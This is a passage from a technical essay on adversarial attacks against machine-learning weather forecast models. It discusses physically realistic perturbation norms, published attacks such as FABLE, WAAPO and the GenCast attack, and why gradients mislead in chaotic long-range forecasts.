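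Analysis errors mostly obey this balance too. Suppose the typical errors are 1 m/s in the wind and 10 m in the height difference, with a correlation of 0.9. Their covariance matrix is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 9 & 100 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the weighted norm that takes the correlation into account is

$$\|\delta\|_{P} = \sqrt{\delta^{\top} P^{-1} \delta}.$$

The table compares three changes. The last column assumes Gaussian errors and gives the chance that a natural error has a larger weighted norm.

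| Change in wind and height difference | Plain norm, raw units | Plain norm, each divided by its error | Weighted norm | Chance of a larger natural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 m/s, +10 m (balanced) | 10.05 | 1.41 | 1.03 | 59% |
| +1 m/s, −10 m | 10.05 | 1.41 | 4.47 | 1 in 22,000 |
| +1 m/s, height unchanged | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.29 | 7% |

The first two changes are the same size under both plain norms, although one is an everyday error and the other almost never happens. By those norms, the wind-only change is the smallest of the three. Under the weighted norm, however, it is more than twice as large as the balanced change, so altering a second variable can make a perturbation more plausible.

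Existing attack software could use this norm with little modification. If the attacker writes $\delta = P^{1/2}z$ and searches over $z$, the allowed set is an ordinary ball. The obstacle is the size of $P$, which has 25 trillion entries for a state of five million values. Forecasting centres only approximate it, using simplified correlation models and ensembles.

### What assimilation does to a false reading

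Data assimilation uses the same kind of matrix for background errors. Suppose the background errors are the numbers above and an instrument measures the wind with a typical error of 1 m/s. If someone raises its reading by 2 m/s, the analysis wind rises by 1 m/s, because the reading and the background get equal weight. The height difference also rises by 9 m because of the covariance, although no pressure measurement was changed.

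The resulting change has a weighted norm of exactly 1, the smallest possible for a wind change of 1 m/s. Assimilation halves the falsification and brings it close to balance, which makes the falsified state look more natural.

On a real grid, the covariances spread the effect of each reading over the surrounding area. In modern systems, the shape of this spread depends on the day's flow. An intruder who falsifies a few instruments can therefore produce only combinations of these broad shapes. Gradient attacks on the finished grid are not restricted to these combinations, so their success is an upper limit on what the intruder could do.

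### On and off the data manifold

Photographs fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, most of which look like static. Researchers call this part the data manifold, and for years they disagreed about whether adversarial examples lie on it. A filter that recognises unnatural inputs might stop examples that lie off the manifold, but examples on it are ordinary mistakes on natural inputs, and only a better classifier will help with those.

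Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue for the first view in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. When a low-dimensional manifold sits in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off it. The training data don't cover those directions, so a classifier can be correct everywhere on the manifold and still misclassify points just off it.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (better known as "Adversarial Spheres"), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used data whose manifold they knew exactly: two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network to tell which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. An attack then moved points along their own sphere, which can't change the correct answer, and still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest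 error was on average 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, though that doesn't prove there were none.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) reconciled much of the disagreement. They found that ordinary attacks on image classifiers leave the manifold, but that searching only on the manifold also finds errors, which become rarer as the classifier generalises better.

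Meteorology has a similar idea, the slow manifold, which is the set of states in which wind and pressure are in balance, without fast gravity waves. The real atmosphere stays near this manifold but not exactly on it. A second relation links geopotential to temperature. In a column of air at rest, the geopotential difference between pressures $p_1$ and $p_2$ is $R\,\bar{T}\ln(p_1/p_2)$, where $\bar T$ is the mean temperature of the air between them and $R$ is 287 J/(kg K). If both relations held exactly, the geopotential field would determine temperature and both wind components, so three of every four numbers in these fields would be redundant. An attacker who could change all four fields independently would then have access to the many directions off the manifold that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe.

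A test can be useful even if its input lies off the manifold of realistic atmospheric states. If someone changes the wind but not the pressure, the physics still determines that the air will radiate gravity waves and return towards balance within hours to about a day, and much of the change may disappear. A learned model that turns the same change into a large, lasting forecast error has responded wrongly, even if no such state ever occurs in nature. This failure is evidence of how the model extrapolates, but not much evidence of how well it forecasts from ordinary analyses.

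Other changes have no correct forecast, so the moving reference $G(x+\delta)$ doesn't exist for them. A solver can't start from negative humidity, for example. Most global solvers also compute geopotential from temperature and surface pressure, so they can't accept a state whose geopotential is inconsistent with those two fields.

Balanced perturbations do have a correct forecast, but unlike the labels of Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, it moves with the input.

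### Millions of small changes

The effect of dimension carries over from images to forecasts, and on paper it is stronger. Suppose a forecast quantity, say the wind over one city, depends about equally on all $n$ values of the starting state. Measure each value in units of its typical error and let $s$ be the unit vector of these dependences, so that each entry is $+1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the state along $s$ by

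$$s\cdot\delta = n \cdot \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt n} = \epsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The GenCast state that Imgrund and colleagues attacked has over five million values. If each value changes by 0.25% of a standard deviation, the L2 norm of the total change is $0.0025 \times \sqrt{5{,}000{,}000}$, or about 5.6 standard deviations.

If the natural errors of the five million values are independent, their combined effect along $s$ has a standard deviation of 1. A shift of 5.6 in the harmful direction would then occur by chance about once in 90 million analyses. The perturbation's total length is also 5.6, compared with about 2,236 for an ordinary analysis error. Changes of 0.25% with random signs would have the same total length, but their typical effect along $s$ would be 0.0025 because they nearly cancel. Choosing the signs therefore makes the effect 2,236 times larger, compared with 387 times for an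 image of 150,000 values.

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) gives the budget of the GenCast attack as 0.07 in normalised units. A change of 0.07 standard deviations is hard to detect from the spread of the values. Because independent variances add, it multiplies the total standard deviation by $\sqrt{1+0.07^2}$, an increase of only 0.25%. If the whole change pointed in one useful direction, however, its length in that direction would be 157.

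These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, but errors at neighbouring points and levels are similar. Suppose the values fall into blocks of 100 that share the same error, leaving only 50,000 independent errors. If the harmful direction is constant within each block, natural errors add up along it and have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. The attacker's shift of 5.6 is then 0.56 standard deviations, which is within the ordinary range of natural errors.

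The opposite happens if the harmful direction alternates in sign within each block. Natural errors then cancel exactly along that direction, so they never produce a shift in it. A plain norm is the same in both cases, but the weighted norm is tiny in the first and infinite in the second. Which case better describes an attack depends on whether the model is sensitive to broad or fine patterns.

Gilmer and colleagues' theorem gives the same scaling for errors that already exist. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi_N^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt{n}$, where $\Phi_N^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a 1% error rate this bound is $2.33/\sqrt n$, however the errors are arranged. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so the nearest error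 is on average at most about 2.33 standard deviations away. A change of that size, spread evenly over five million coordinates, moves each one by 0.1% of a standard deviation.

The proof needs points spread evenly over a sphere. Weather states are distributed very differently, so the proof doesn't establish a similar result for forecast models, even if one defines an error as a miss larger than some threshold. With 50,000 independent directions, the figure would rise to 1% per direction.

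### FABLE and fine ripples

Several groups have designed attacks on weather models in which the altered input is meant to look realistic. FABLE, the attack by Deng and colleagues, splits the input into coarse and fine parts with a Haar wavelet transform. For each pair of neighbouring values, the transform records their sum and their difference, both divided by $\sqrt2$. Doing this along time, latitude and longitude gives eight components. The component made only of sums holds the broad pattern, and the one made only of differences holds ripples that change sign from one point to the next. The attack leaves the broad pattern unchanged and penalises changes to the other seven components, with smaller penalties for finer components.

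They tested it on CLCRN, which forecasts daily weather at 1,320 points in North America, and on a version of Nvidia's FourCastNet that they retrained to forecast one variable at a time on a coarse global grid of 5.625 degrees. In the temperature experiments, the attacker tries to shift the forecast at a chosen place by 9 to 10 K. The limit on each value is 2.5 standard deviations, or 53 K for the global temperature data. This limit rules out almost nothing, so the wavelet penalty is the main restriction on the input changes.

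For global temperature, FABLE's mean change to the input was 0.0087 standard deviations, about 0.18 K, compared with 0.0207 for ALA, an ordinary gradient attack. FABLE's smaller changes came with a larger error relative to the attacker's goal at the targeted points, 3.05 in standardised units against 0.63 for ALA. On CLCRN, the two attacks hit their temperature targets about equally well (0.37 and 0.36), but FABLE disturbed the rest of the forecast about half as much.

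Deng and colleagues judge realism by autocorrelation, which measures how closely values resemble their neighbours in space and time. This is a weak test because a change can pass it and still be physically impossible. In one of their experiments, FABLE alters ERA5's incident solar radiation, the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere. The date, time and latitude fix this variable almost completely, so practically any change to it is impossible. Yet FABLE's changes had a mean size of 0.0024 standard deviations and shifted the spatial autocorrelation by 0.0003, both the lowest values FABLE achieved in the four experiments.

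The preference for ripples is also questionable. Fine ripples barely affect autocorrelation because the broad pattern dominates it, and Deng and colleagues prove a version of this. But the weighted norm penalizes ripples more than broad changes wherever neighbouring errors are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, raising two neighbours by one standard error gives a norm of 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other gives 4.47, exactly as in the wind and height example. Points on the CLCRN grid are only about 100 km apart, so their temperature errors are likely to be strongly correlated. These experiments also can't test balance because each model uses a single variable, and Deng and colleagues leave consistency between variables to future work.

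### WAAPO and the single temperature field

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif and colleagues present WAAPO, an attack that restricts the perturbation to a few variables and, optionally, to one region. It also penalizes values beyond each field's usual maximum and abrupt differences between neighbouring points. The model is FourCastNet with 20 variables on a 0.25-degree grid, and the attacker tries to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather expected at 120 hours.

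Changing only the two-metre temperature was enough to bring the forecast temperatures close to the target. When the change was confined to a patch over South America, the forecast changed only there and matched the target less well, possibly because the model mixes information between regions. Without the smoothness penalty, the patch was plainly visible on a map. Most of these results appear as maps, with few error values.

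Arif and colleagues describe the perturbations as smaller than random noise. They compare total lengths, and the temperature-only change was 0.565 times as long as noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every variable. But the noise covers 20 variables and the attack covers one. Its root-mean-square size within the temperature field is

$$0.565 \times 0.3 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.76$$

standard deviations. If FourCastNet's unit is close to the 21 K in the *FABLE* data, that is about 16 K over the whole globe. The regional attack has a ratio of only 0.105, but it covers 60,000 of roughly a million grid points, and the same calculation gives 0.59 standard deviations, or about 12 K. A duty forecaster would notice either one immediately.

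Arif and colleagues count it as a success that winds and surface pressure stayed the same while the temperature changed. This keeps the number of altered fields low, but it has the same problem as the wind-only row of the table. The air a few hundred metres up also keeps its old temperature. Physics-based models usually calculate the two-metre temperature from the ground and the lowest layer of air instead of storing it in the starting state, so a solver would have no such input to alter and couldn't produce a correct forecast for comparison.

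A smooth change to the input is not necessarily physically possible. A warming of 16 K, for example, would be absurd even if it varied gently across space. A penalty on abrupt differences would also discourage real cold fronts, which can drop the temperature by 10 K over a short distance.

### Checking ranges, and asking the model itself

Another common check is whether the altered values fall within the range seen in past data. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025) apply it to an attack on GraphCast that tries to move the predicted track of a tropical cyclone, with each input value limited to three standard deviations. The altered winds and pressures stayed within the range of 285 earlier cyclones, but the geopotential at 500 hPa, about halfway up the atmosphere by mass, reached 63,339 m²/s², which they call a slight excess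 over the previous maximum of 59,110.

The geopotential exceeds the record by the equivalent of about 430 metres in height. With normal surface pressure, the air below that level would have to be 21 K warmer on average than in the most extreme case on record. The winds and pressures that passed the check may also be impossible, because it tests only whether a value has ever occurred somewhere. It would accept the central pressure of a typhoon in the middle of a calm high-pressure area.

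Ueyama and colleagues come closest to a perturbation that stays on the manifold. They use GenCast to search for interventions that would reduce extreme rainfall. At each stage of noise removal, they nudge the weather state towards one that leads to less rain 12 hours later, so the remaining stages can pull it back towards weather that is likely under the model. For comparison, they adapted the direct attack by Imgrund and colleagues. They tested both methods on 219 extreme events from 2022, allowing changes only to temperature and wind.

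The direct attack removed 95% of the rain in the target area, often with no increase nearby in the examples shown. The guided method removed between 31% and 85%, depending on its strength, and some of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, as expected if the water still has to fall somewhere. At every strength, the guided method changed the input less than the direct attack did. Its changes were largest in the lower and middle atmosphere, where heavy rain forms, while the direct attack's were largest higher up.

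Two further checks are less convincing. Ueyama and colleagues show that guided states stay closer to natural ones in GenCast's internal representation, but GenCast also produced those states, so the check is partly circular. They also tested the perturbations in GraphCast, and in the three cases they show, both kinds reduced the rain in India and Brazil, while the guided one did better in Japan. But GraphCast was trained on the same kind of reanalysis data as GenCast and may have the same errors.

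Neither method changes the geopotential, so any warming or cooling that doesn't cancel out within a layer breaks the relation between temperature and height, and changes to the rotating part of the wind lack the matching pressure change. Even the guided states are therefore only approximately physical. Ueyama and colleagues say a run with a physics-based model would be the more rigorous test, but warn that it would need a balanced starting state and that an unbalanced change might quickly die out. If the change died out and the rain returned in the physics-based model but not in GenCast, the dry forecast would be GenCast's error.

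## Finding the worst input: gradients and when they mislead

An attacker has to find a damaging perturbation within the allowed limit. Random guessing is hopeless with five million values, so almost every attack follows the gradient of the loss. When the search fails, either the model has no weakness within the limit or the gradient pointed in the wrong direction. The second case is called gradient masking, and it has often made image classifiers look far more robust than they were.

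*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses the term "gradient masking" broadly. It covers gradients that are useless because they are tiny, are noisy or point the wrong way, or because the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. A staircase function is an extreme case because it is flat between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, however high the steps are.

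Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found gradient masking in seven of nine published defences and identified three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, stochastic gradients vary between runs, and vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long chains of computation. All three also occur in forecast models, though not as deliberate defences.

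### Clipping and rounding

Gradients shatter when a computation contains a step without a useful derivative. Some defences, for example, first pass the picture through a non-differentiable filter that removes noise. Athalye and colleagues run the real filter when they compute the network's output. When they compute the gradient, they treat the filter as if it did nothing, because its output closely resembles its input. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to adversarial examples.

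The most common step of this type in forecasting is clipping. Rain can't be negative, so a model may replace negative values with zero. Suppose an attacker wants a dry forecast to show rain at a place where the network's raw output is −0.3 mm, which the last layer clips to 0. A very small input change leaves the clipped value at 0, so the gradient is exactly zero, even if a somewhat larger change would raise the raw output by 0.5 mm and produce rain. The attacker can avoid this problem by differentiating the raw output instead.

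Clipping the inputs seems to matter less. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for the starting states from which GraphCast makes its best forecasts. The search occasionally produced slightly negative humidity values. They set these to zero, which had a negligible effect on the results.

Rounding makes the result of any computation change in small steps instead of smoothly. In single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, a temperature near 280 K changes in steps of about 0.00003 K, far below any realistic perturbation budget. But many networks run partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. If an attacker raises a standardised input from 1.5 to 1.503, conversion to bfloat16 rounds it back to 1.5. An equally small change to an input near a rounding boundary can shift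 it by the full 1/128, so a coarse format makes small attacks erratic but doesn't rule them out.

### Random draws

GenCast's output depends on its random noise $z$ as well as on its input, so write it as $f(x,z)$. The gradient for one draw of noise is correct for that draw and may be wrong for the next. Athalye and colleagues attack randomised classifiers through the average loss, using the identity

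$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\ell(f(x,z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x,z))\big].$$

In practice, the attacker averages the gradients from several draws. The random part of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth of its single-draw size.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend first attacking the model with its random noise held fixed. If the attack fails even then, randomness isn't the reason, and the attack probably contains a mistake. Once it works, the tester can gradually bring the randomness back. They also warn that a huge number of possible random draws may offer little protection, since a perturbation that works on a moderate number of them often works on the rest. Both points apply directly to weather ensembles.

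### Why gradients explode in long forecasts

Write $x_k = f(x_{k-1})$ for the state after $k$ steps of an autoregressive forecast and $J_k$ for the Jacobian of step $k$. (If the network needs two past states, $x$ contains both.) By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss on the final state with respect to the initial one is

$$\nabla_{x_0}\ell = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_T^{\top}\,\nabla_{x_T}\ell .$$

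Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace failures in a wide range of systems, including robot simulations and molecular dynamics, to this product of Jacobians. The product grows exponentially with the number of steps if each Jacobian stretches some direction by a factor slightly above 1, and it shrinks toward zero if every Jacobian shrinks all directions.

With one doubling a day and a six-hour step, the factor per step is $2^{1/4}$, or about 1.19. The product of these factors is 1,024 over ten days (forty steps) and about 4.3 billion over 32 days.

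*On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that this is unavoidable for recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step. If the network's states settle into chaotic motion, its loss gradients must diverge as the sequence gets longer. The core of the proof applies to any system whose next state depends only on the present one.

Athalye and colleagues met exploding gradients in classifier defences that run the image through an optimisation loop before classifying it. They avoided the problem by searching only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, which let them drop the loop from the computation. The loop in a forecasting model can't be dropped because it computes the forecast. A weather model whose gradients stayed small over ten days would also have the wrong physics, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Metz and colleagues note that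 recurrent networks built to prevent exploding gradients lose the ability to represent chaos.

The size of the gradient is easy to handle, since most attacks rescale it or use only its sign. The harder problem is that the gradient describes the forecast accurately only for extremely small perturbations. A perturbation that starts at 1% of natural variability (the typical difference between two unrelated weather states) and doubles every day reaches 100% after about 6.6 days ($\log_2 100$), then stops growing. Extrapolating from the gradient gives an error of ten times natural variability at day ten, which is impossible. The perturbation would have to start below 0.1% for the gradient to be useful at day ten.

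The 6.6-day figure assumes that errors double about once a day, as Vonich and Hakim report for GraphCast. If they double only every two days, as Selz and Craig's figures imply, the figure for a 1% perturbation rises to about 13 days. But an attacker looks for perturbations that grow faster than average, so the gradient will usually fail sooner for an attack than for a random error.

Metz and colleagues illustrate what the loss looks like past that point with the function

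$$\ell(x) = 0.1\sin(wx/\pi) + (x/10)^2 + 0.1,$$

a broad valley covered in ripples. If $w$ is 100, the slope of the valley at $x=5$ is 0.1, while the slope of the ripples swings between −3.2 and 3.2. The gradient at any one point therefore mostly describes the nearest ripple. Averaging the function over a neighbourhood with a standard deviation of 0.3 removes the ripples almost completely and leaves the valley.

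An attacker can estimate the slope of the averaged function without derivatives by evaluating the loss at random nearby points and seeing where it is higher. For strongly rippled functions, this crude estimate has lower variance than an average of exact gradients. The number of evaluations needed, however, grows with the number of inputs. The method is practical for the 102 inputs of Roy and colleagues' heat exchanger, but with five million grid values, the attacker would have to restrict the search to a few broad patterns.

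Metz and colleagues also tried to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk by following the exact gradient through 400 simulation steps, but this never worked, despite an extensive search over settings. Cutting the chain of derivatives at regular intervals worked, but only for a narrow range of interval lengths. This is a standard remedy when the same adjustable parameters act at every step, because each short piece of the chain still contains some information about them. It doesn't help someone who perturbs only the initial state, because a cut anywhere in the chain removes every path from the final forecast back to the input. Only a loss on the part of the forecast before the first cut still has a gradient with respect to the input.

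### Lengthening the window in stages

Vonich and Hakim start with that earlier part. They look for a small change to the starting state that improves the forecast, so they use the gradient to reduce the loss, while an attacker would use it to increase the same chaotic loss. Their version of GraphCast has a one-degree grid and takes two input states six hours apart. The loss is the squared error against ERA5, averaged over every step of the forecast.

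They had found in earlier work that the search became difficult for windows longer than about five days, so they now begin with a two-day window and improve the starting state for 100 steps. They then repeatedly extend the window by three days and continue from the improved state. Windows of 11 to 17 days get 50 steps each and longer ones get 25, so a 32-day forecast takes 575 steps over eleven windows. They also take smaller steps for windows beyond 14 days. Meteorologists have used a similar staged method in data assimilation since the 1990s.

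The method probably works because it keeps the remaining error small enough for the gradient to be useful. Suppose it has reduced the error at the end of a five-day window to 5% of natural variability. If the error doubles daily, it reaches 40% after three more days, still below saturation. An uncorrected initial error of 1% would have saturated before day eight, and a search that began with the eight-day window would have encountered the ripples from the start.

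Numerical precision sets another limit. Vonich and Hakim, working in single precision, stopped at 14 days because longer windows require ever finer adjustments to the starting state. Rounding a number of order one to single precision introduces an error of up to $6\times10^{-8}$. If that error doubles every day, it grows to roughly 0.001 after 14 days and would reach roughly 256 after 32 days if nothing stopped the growth. In double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, the rounding error starts at roughly $10^{-16}$ and is still below one millionth after 32 days.

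They therefore switched to double precision for the longer windows and reached 32 days before their graphics processor ran out of its 80 GB of memory. Each optimisation took about four hours. They ran the optimisation for 732 starting times in single precision and 61 in double, and the forecasts improved in every case.

Good starting states existed, but finding them took staged windows and sometimes extra precision. So if a plain gradient attack on a ten-day forecast finds no damaging input, that is weak evidence that none exists.

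However, an attacker can't always copy the method. Vonich and Hakim have a target for every six hours of the forecast because they know what the weather did. Someone who wants a false storm on day ten has a target only for that day, and would first have to invent a plausible sequence of weather leading up to it.

### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by attacking forecasts two days ahead, well before errors saturate. Their main obstacle was GenCast's random, many-stage process for producing each state. They assume that the attacker has the model's full architecture and weights, which is realistic because the leading research models are public. The attacker perturbs both gridded states that GenCast takes as input. Those states don't exist yet when the attacker prepares the perturbation, but GenCast can predict them from earlier ones.

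An attacker without the weights would find this much harder. A method that only observes outputs needs at least 1,000 queries, which would take 500 days on an operational model that runs every 12 hours. The attacker could instead train a copy of the model on its published forecasts, but that would also be slow.

The attack perturbs every variable over the whole grid, although the abstract says that it alters less than 0.1% of the measurements. The percentages in the experiments are increases in noise, at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. Imgrund and colleagues estimate this error from the difference between GenCast's 12-hour forecasts and ERA5. They reason that one of about 100 satellites contributes roughly 1% of the observation error, and choose the lower figure of 0.25% to be cautious.

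Even this definition allows two readings. If the perturbation's standard deviation is 0.25% of the background error's, a variable with a typical error of 1 K changes by about 0.0025 K. If the standard deviation of the total noise may rise by 0.25%, the change can be about 0.07 K. This is 28 times larger because variances add.

The second reading is more likely. It matches the budget that Ueyama and colleagues give for this attack, and the way Imgrund and colleagues add variances when they calculate how easily a statistical test would detect it. It also fits their result for a weaker attack, DP-Attacker, which reached its temperature goal within the 0.25% limit on average and which the test would detect 46% of the time. Under the first reading, the total variance would rise by only six parts in a million, about a hundredth of the sampling error in a variance estimated from five million values,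 so the test could hardly detect the attack that often.

#### Computing a usable gradient

GenCast removes noise in 40 stages for each 12-hour step, so a two-day forecast has 160 stages. Differentiating through all of them would take too much computation. Earlier attacks on diffusion models pick one noise level at random and remove all the noise from there in a single jump. A perturbation has little effect at a low noise level, because the next state is already nearly finished. It has more influence at a high level, but the result then depends heavily on the random noise drawn.

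Imgrund and colleagues instead divide the noise schedule into intervals, draw one level from each, and run the network through them in order. They use two intervals, which cuts the 160 stages to eight. The search takes 50 steps and draws new noise at each one. It follows a running average of recent gradients (momentum), which probably smooths out some of the randomness, much as Athalye and colleagues' averaging does. The step size shrinks as the search proceeds.

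#### Results at 100 sites

They drew 100 sites at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and assigned each a random time in 2022. At every site they tried to raise the forecast wind speed, temperature and rainfall, at several budgets. The forecast was the median of five ensemble members on a one-degree grid. An attack succeeded if it pushed the variable past a threshold for extreme weather, which they derived from the 99th percentile of yearly maximum deviations from the seasonal norm.

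The table shows the average results. The last three rows come from an ablation that removed parts of the attack and repeated it on 200 of the 1,500 combinations of site, variable and budget.

| | Wind speed | Temperature | Rainfall in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | below 0.05% |
| Change in the forecast at the full 0.25% | +30.7 m/s | +24.6 °C | +221 mm |
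| Effect without momentum and shrinking steps | 89.3% of full attack | 93.1% | 54.4% |
| Effect with a single noise level | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| Effect without either improvement | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

An extra 30.7 m/s, averaged over 12 hours, is comparable to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. Sites further from the equator needed somewhat more noise, which Imgrund and colleagues suspect is due to the uneven spacing of the latitude–longitude grid. Even at the most resistant sites, the noise stayed within the limit.

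They also compared their attack with two existing ones that use a single noise level. AdvDM comes from research on protecting artists' pictures from imitation by image generators, and DP-Attacker targets diffusion models that control robots. Neither reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain within the budget, and only DP-Attacker reached it for temperature. The gap between these attacks and the new one grew with the budget.

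Anyone who tested GenCast with only the two older attacks would have concluded that its wind and rain forecasts withstand this budget. In the ablation, the measured effect on rainfall falls to less than a fifth with the crudest search. GenCast was equally vulnerable in every row of the table, so the differences come from the quality of the gradient estimate and the search. The full attack still replaces 40 stages with two, so the true worst case may be worse than the published figures.

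Three further experiments hid real disasters from forecasts about two and a half days before the peak. The attack made the predicted Cyclone Amphan (2020) drop its rain over the sea instead of the target area. It moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. For the European heat wave of 2006, it replaced extreme heat with temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, much colder than the attack required.

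The Katrina attack had to lower the wind at one place and raise it at another. Combining two goals in one loss can make the gradient misleading in a way not covered by Athalye and colleagues' three kinds of misleading gradient. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) shows that when an attack on a classifier combines two terms, the gradient of one can dominate the other and steer the search in a poor direction. A forecast loss that sums over dozens of variables in different units seems at least as vulnerable to this problem.

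Imgrund and colleagues showed that GenCast has poor tamper resistance at this budget. They did not run a physics-based model from the same perturbed states, so their results don't show how much of the error comes from GenCast responding differently than the real atmosphere would. A large effect from small changes could still be physical, because the attack coordinates the changes over the whole globe to affect one place, and real dynamics can also concentrate energy. A North Sea coast at 5 °C during a heat wave looks much more like a model error than a physical response. The hurricane track is harder to judge because it can be very sensitive to the surrounding winds.

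### A search that never starts

Regression models have a trap that classifiers don't. Suppose an attacker tries to push the forecast as far as possible from the model's own clean forecast, and maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|^2 .$$

The gradient of the loss $\|F(x+\delta)-F(x)\|^2$ with respect to $\delta$ is $2J^{\top}\big(F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $x+\delta$. At $\delta=0$ the term in parentheses is zero, so the gradient is zero for any model. For the one-variable model with slope 4, the loss is $16\delta^2$ and its derivative is $32\delta$. Moving in either direction from $\delta=0$ increases the loss, but the gradient at that point doesn't indicate a direction to move.

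The fast gradient sign method then returns a perturbation of zero. Projected gradient descent also stays at its starting point, however many steps it takes. The evaluation would show no damage at any budget, and the model would appear perfectly robust. If the attacker uses the plain distance instead of its square, the gradient at zero is undefined, and some software returns an error value that at least reveals the problem.

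Attacks on classifiers rarely start with a zero gradient because they measure the loss against the label. A classifier never assigns the correct label a probability of exactly 1, so the loss has a slope even at the clean image. A fixed-reference attack on a forecast avoids the problem for a similar reason, since every real forecast has some error to enlarge. The attack on GenCast could start from $\delta=0$ because its loss was the forecast wind, temperature or rain itself. But a faithfulness test can remove the solver's own forecast error by comparing changes in the network's output with changes in the solver's. That difference is zero at $\delta=0$, and so is its gradient.

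Starting from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ solves the problem. The first gradient is then approximately $2J^{\top}J\delta_0$. Each later step multiplies the perturbation's component along each singular vector by the square of that vector's growth factor, so the fastest-growing direction gradually dominates. This is the power method, a standard way to compute the leading singular vector. When perturbations are small, the attack converges to the same vectors that ECMWF uses for its ensemble.

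Finding the fastest-growing direction may take many steps. If the two fastest directions grow by factors of 10 and 9, each step increases the ratio between them by only 23%, and ten steps increase it about eightfold. A single-step attack from a random start does little more than amplify that start.

Random starts are also standard advice for classifiers. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten and say they can reduce the perturbation an attack needs by 10%, but consider it enough to check once that random starts make no difference. An attack that maximizes the distance from the clean forecast needs at least one random start.

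The problem is harder to notice with a random ensemble model. If the clean and perturbed forecasts use different noise, they differ even at $\delta=0$, so the gradient there isn't zero. On average, though, it points towards inputs that widen the ensemble's spread, which may have little to do with what the attacker wanted. Using the same noise for both forecasts avoids this but makes the gradient zero at $\delta=0$ again.

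### Which warning signs still work

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masked gradients, and Carlini and colleagues turn them into a checklist for testing defences. Most of the checks follow from simple logic. For example, a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a good attack can't do less damage when the budget grows. The table shows how well the checks carry over to forecasts when the attacker wants the largest possible error rather than a particular false forecast.

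| What a sound attack should show | Forecasts of a few days | Forecasts beyond saturation |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget does at least as much damage | Yes | Yes, but the curve may be flat |
| Many small steps do at least as well as one large step | Yes | Can fail through chaos alone |
| Gradient attacks beat gradient-free attacks | Usually | Can fail through chaos alone |
| Gradient attacks beat random perturbations | Yes, clearly | Little difference |
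| An unlimited budget always succeeds | Depends on the reference | Depends on the reference |
| The attack works once the noise is fixed | Yes | Yes, as far as random perturbations do |

If damage falls as the perturbation budget grows, the search for the worst input has failed, whether the model forecasts weather or classifies images. Damage that stays level as the budget grows is harder to interpret. Athalye and colleagues treat it as suspicious because a much larger budget should break many more images. In a three-week forecast, however, even a tiny perturbation leads to unrelated weather, and a larger one can't make it more unrelated. The tester should compare the damage with natural variability before suspecting the gradient.

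In a classifier, random sampling shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, and if it does, the gradient is probably at fault. This is still a good test for forecasts of two or three days, and it takes little compute. But once forecast errors have saturated, random and carefully chosen perturbations do about equally well, so a tie no longer helps us judge the gradient.

Carlini and colleagues consider it strong evidence of gradient masking when a gradient-free attack beats a gradient attack. Metz and colleagues' results make that conclusion unsafe for chaotic systems, where an exact gradient can be a worse guide than a crude estimate from loss values. In both cases the tester should stop relying on that gradient. But in a chaotic system, the tester shouldn't infer that something peculiar to the model is masking its weaknesses, because a physics-based solver would produce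 the same result. The same caution applies when a single large step beats many small ones, since the small steps can get stuck on the nearest small peak in the loss.

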